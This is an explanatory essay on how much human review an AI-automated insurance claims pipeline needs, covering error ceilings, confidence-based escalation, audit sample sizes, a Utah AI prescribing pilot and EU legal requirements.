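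The risk of automating a workflow is hard to quantify, as an attempt to do so for a real disaster shows. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) define expected loss as the product of the chance of a failure, the chance that it leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the severity of that harm. They apply this to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a software update reactivated old code. Assuming a maximum exposure of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure causes harm, they infer that each update had a 98% chance of failing.

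That calculation treats one disaster as the average result of an update. A firm with that failure rate would not have survived its first few updates. A long-run average is also of little use to a firm that a single loss can put out of business, and Knight Capital's loss used up nearly all its capital.

The alternative is to set a fixed limit on errors. Lonkar proposes a separate limit on the error rate for each critical field, such as the amount or the account number, so that good results on other fields cannot make up for exceeding it. Suppose one system always reads four of five fields correctly but gets the account number right only 70% of the time, while another reads each field correctly 93% of the time. The first has the higher average, 94%, but sends three payments in ten to the wrong account. Under Lonkar's rule, the upper end of the confidence interval for each critical field's error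 rate must be below that field's limit. If no setting of the system achieves that, the system cannot run without review. Nobody may relax the limits after seeing the results.

A ceiling on the error rate still implies a price for each error prevented. If an insurer adds a $4 review of each payment to cut misdirected payments from 1% to 0.2%, it pays $500 for each one it prevents. A ceiling helps because the insurer has to set it before anyone has a reason to argue for a probability that suits them.

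Limiting the size of a loss avoids the problem more directly. If Knight Capital's losses built up evenly, an automatic halt after five minutes would have limited them to about $49 million, however likely the fault was. A daily cap on the claims pipeline's payouts works the same way.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

Escalation by score, also called *selective review*, is a middle option between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a 2026 modelling study, finds that a system that escalates 500 actions a day can be more dangerous than one that escalates five, because routine cases use up the attention reviewers need for the dangerous one. The best threshold for escalation also depends on the length of the reviewers' queue.

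How far a threshold can be trusted depends on the evidence that high-scoring outputs are right. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) presents a way to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. In the paper, one model answers a question, and a second model scores the answer and comments on it. The first model revises its answer until the score reaches the threshold or it runs out of attempts. If the score reaches the threshold, the answer is released; otherwise, the question goes to a person. The organisation has to choose the threshold and the limit on attempts.

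To choose the threshold and limit, the method runs the system on pilot questions, assigning each question a candidate threshold at random. An expert judges whether each answer that passes is right. After a fixed number of judgments, the method tests every combination of threshold and limit. It approves a combination only if so few of its released answers were wrong that the result would be unlikely if the true error rate were at or above the tolerance.

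Testing many combinations raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck, so the method sets a stricter standard for each to keep the overall risk low. It then picks the approved combination that releases the most answers. If it approves none, people review every answer. With a tolerance of 5% and an allowed risk of 10%, there is at least a 90% chance that the chosen combination's true error rate is at most 5%. This guarantee holds for any finite number of judgments, even if the second model's scores are inaccurate.

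Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about company financial reports, with three thresholds and up to ten attempts. The answers were right 54% of the time on the first attempt and 89% on the tenth.

| Rule | Questions released without review | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated with 1,000 judgments | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Calibrated with 3,000 judgments | 17.5% | 1.2% |
| Calibrated with 5,000 judgments | 24.2% | 1.2% |
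| Score of at least 0.95, five times in a row | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| Perfect score, three times in a row | 1.3% | 0% |

The last two rows, which use the model's scores without expert judgments, show that scores alone are a poor guide. Too many errors got through even when the model scored an answer 0.95 or higher five times in a row.

More judgments gave the method enough evidence to approve an already good rule, which was to release any answer that gets a perfect score within ten attempts. They did not make the released answers more accurate. The method approved the rule in 3 of 30 trials with 1,000 judgments and in 29 of 30 with 5,000. On a harder set of questions, the same rule was wrong only 1.5% of the time, but 800 judgments were never enough to approve it at a 5% tolerance. The number of judgments needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the tolerance.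 In a simulation, it rose from 600 with a gap of five percentage points to 16,300 with a gap of one. Cho and Sun prove that no other method can avoid this growth.

At $4 each, the 5,000 judgments would cost $20,000 and save about 97 cents per question, so they would pay for themselves after about 21,000 questions. A pilot with 1,000 judgments would cost $4,000 but take 40,000 questions to pay for itself. Either is much cheaper if handlers would have reviewed the pilot cases anyway.

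The guarantee covers the average error rate of released answers, so one kind of claim could be wrong far more often than the rest. It also requires that the models stay the same and that future cases resemble the pilot. Above all, it assumes the experts make no mistakes. If they notice only 80% of errors, a rule with a true error rate of 6% appears to have a rate of 4.8% and can pass a 5% test. The study used the benchmark's answers in place of live experts' judgments, and the researchers corrected those answers with an AI assistant's help.

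### Why equally accurate systems need different amounts of review

Selective review depends on how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which accuracy does not measure. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and cases where confidence fell below a threshold went to a human reviewer.

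The researchers used half the cases to choose the threshold that needed the least review, and the other half to check whether the combined human and AI system reached 76% reliability. Two systems were almost equally accurate on their own.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 68% | 60% |
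| Cases sent to a person | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate at which the system still qualifies | 68% | 81% |

GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human work because its confidence predicted its correctness less reliably. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence predicted correctness. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that met the requirement sent every case to a person.

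The review rates are higher than a 76% target strictly needs because the researchers chose thresholds with a five-point safety margin and required the lower end of the confidence interval to clear 76%. Both systems therefore ended up well above the target. Sending a random fifth of cases to people would be enough to average 76%. The confidence signal was useful at the higher reliability the systems actually reached, since random selection would have had to send about 75% of Sonnet 5's cases to people to reach 85.6%.

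All these results assume that reviewers resolve 90% of the cases they receive, a rate the study did not measure. An insurer can therefore compare its reviewers' results on a planted-error test with the last row of the table. If they resolved only 75% of cases, Sonnet 5 would still qualify and GPT-5.4 would not. Chatrath and colleagues allow for a separate limit on severe losses, but their test counted every wrong verdict equally.

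### How many clean cases an audit needs

Once some claims go out unreviewed, the insurer has to keep checking a random sample of them. A sample with no errors does not prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is η, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − η)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below η, this chance has to be no more than 5%, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − η).

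This is Lonkar's formula, which is approximately 3/η. For a ceiling of 1%, the insurer needs 299 clean cases, which cost about $1,200 to review. It needs 59 for a ceiling of 5% and 2,995 for a ceiling of 0.1%.

Each error in the sample raises the number of cases required. For the 1% ceiling, the insurer needs 473 cases with one error and 628 with two. It has to choose one of these plans in advance, because if it restarts the count after every error, even a poor pipeline will eventually produce 299 clean cases in a row.

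A good pipeline can easily fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the ceiling, there is only a 22% chance that 299 cases contain no errors. A pipeline of that quality is more likely to pass a test that uses a larger sample and allows a few errors.

The sample must also be larger if the auditor misses some errors. If she detects 80% of them, finding none in 299 cases shows only that the true error rate is below about 1.25%, and she needs 373 clean cases to show that it is below 1%. Lonkar also warns against treating related documents as independent. Three hundred invoices from the same plumber provide little evidence of how well the pipeline reads invoices from anyone else.

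### Loosening review in stages

A pilot in Utah shows how an organisation can reduce review as evidence builds up. In October 2026, the state began allowing an AI system from Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

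The stages differ in cost and in what they can prevent. In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it. In the second, a physician still sees every decision, but the patient may already have started treatment. Acting before review is easier to accept for a skin cream than for a bank transfer.

By the audit formula, if physicians catch every error and find none among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. A system with a true error rate of 1% has a 37% chance of producing no errors in those 100 cases, so the first stage mainly guards against a system that fails often. After 500 cases without an error, the upper limit falls to 0.6%.

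From then on, review is meant to detect whether the system gets worse. Suppose the weekly sample has 20 cases and the error rate rises to 5%. The first week's sample has a 64% chance of containing an error, and the first three weeks' samples together have a 95% chance. A rare but serious error could go unnoticed for far longer.

The Utah Department of Commerce's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months from the launch of the service. It relaxes certain state rules but does not endorse the technology, and patients who suffer physical harm can still seek compensation under any law it doesn't waive. An insurer copying this arrangement should loosen review only when the results justify it. Reaching the hundredth claim is not a reason to loosen review if reviewers have been finding errors.

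### What the law requires

The law requires some reviews regardless of cost. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Gaube and colleagues describe its purpose as reducing the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override or disregard an output, and stop the system. The Article does not generally require a person to approve every output. Its strictest rule requires two people to confirm a result, and applies to certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features.

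These duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The list includes AI for recruitment, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance, so a pipeline for burst-pipe claims is probably outside it. Under the original Act, the duties were to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a company has to check the amended text for the date that applies.

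Data protection law may matter more for claims. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Darapaneni and colleagues cite it as a case where a person must review every decision, but that reading is too strict because the Article has exceptions, including for decisions necessary for a contract. Under that exception, the customer can still demand that a person intervene.

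### Whether people are owed a human decision

The break-even test measures a review's value only by the errors it prevents. Some people think this leaves out the main reason for having one. In their view, when the insurer refuses a customer's claim, it owes her a decision by someone who can hear her side, give reasons and answer for the result. They compare this to a defendant's right to a hearing, which holds even if a machine would reach the right verdict slightly more often.

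In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) argue that ordinary cost calculations of automation leave out lost expertise, weaker resilience, future regulation and damage to public trust. Their procedure scores a job on each of these and keeps a person involved if any score is too high. For example, an adviser in a bank branch keeps the final decision because customers expect to deal with a human. Staff at Santander bank's AI lab set the weights and cutoffs by consensus, so the scores make a company's priorities explicit but do not show that they are correct.

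However, a review that lowers accuracy harms other customers. The reviewer in an earlier example, who made a 99% accurate step slightly worse, would add about 39 wrong decisions across 10,000 claims, and it is hard to argue that those 39 people are better off because a human was involved. Gaube and colleagues add that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for harm without the power to prevent it. A handler who approves 97% of what she sees, with no time to open the file, can be blamed for a wrong decision but can't properly account for it.

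An appeal may meet the obligation better than routine human approval. A handler who reviews a refused claim at the customer's request has a specific objection to consider and a reason to read the file, and everyone else gets the more accurate automatic decision. But appeals help only customers who know that something is wrong, and someone who receives a firmly worded letter about an exclusion for slow leaks may believe it. Having a person examine every refusal before it goes out, and leaving approved claims to the break-even test, therefore seems reasonable, because customers have the most at stake in a refusal and are least able to spot a mistake in one.

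### The claims pipeline from start to finish

In the running example, the insurer first estimates what each possible error would cost, including the customer's losses. The savings in the table come from reviewing that step alone, which prevents an error in 4% of claims and costs $4.

| Possible error | Loss if it escapes | Expected saving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread invoice total | $1,800 | $72 | Human review |
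| Wrong policy clause | $2,100 | $84 | Human review |
| Deductible left out | $300 | $12 | Fixed test |
| Wrong reason in the letter | $20 | $0.80 | No separate review |
| Wrong account number | $2,100 | $84 | Fixed test |

Two of the errors need no human attention. A fixed test checks the subtraction, and another compares the account number with the customer's record. Having a handler review the letter is not worth the $4 it would cost.

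That leaves the invoice total and the policy clause, which one handler can check together just before payment. She enters the invoice total herself before seeing the extracted one. If she still catches 80% of errors, her review prevents an average loss of $156 per claim. She is more likely to reach 80% in four minutes when checking two outputs than when checking five.

A second reviewer would also pass the test. If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer would prevent a further $15.60 of loss per claim at a cost of $4. The insurer should try this on a sample first, in case the handlers become less careful.

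The insurer then asks which claims could skip human review. An uncaught error in one of the two remaining steps costs $1,950 on average, so review saves money whenever the chance of an error is above 0.26%. The insurer would need 1,167 cases without an error to show that high-scoring burst-pipe claims are below that level, and the pipeline's error rate in these steps is currently about 10%. It therefore sends every burst-pipe claim to a handler.

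If the insurer adds small claims for spoiled food, where an error costs $200, the threshold is 2.5%, and 119 clean cases among the high-scoring claims are enough. Handlers review all of these claims until the audit is complete. After that, high-scoring claims go straight to payment, but handlers still examine every refusal and check a weekly random sample that includes a few planted errors. A cap of $20,000 a day on automatic payments limits the damage if the same fault affects every claim.

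When the burst-pipe claim with the misread invoice goes through this system, the handler's $2,400 does not match the extracted $4,200. The system blocks the payment, logs her correction against the extraction step and reruns the last three steps. The customer then receives $2,100.
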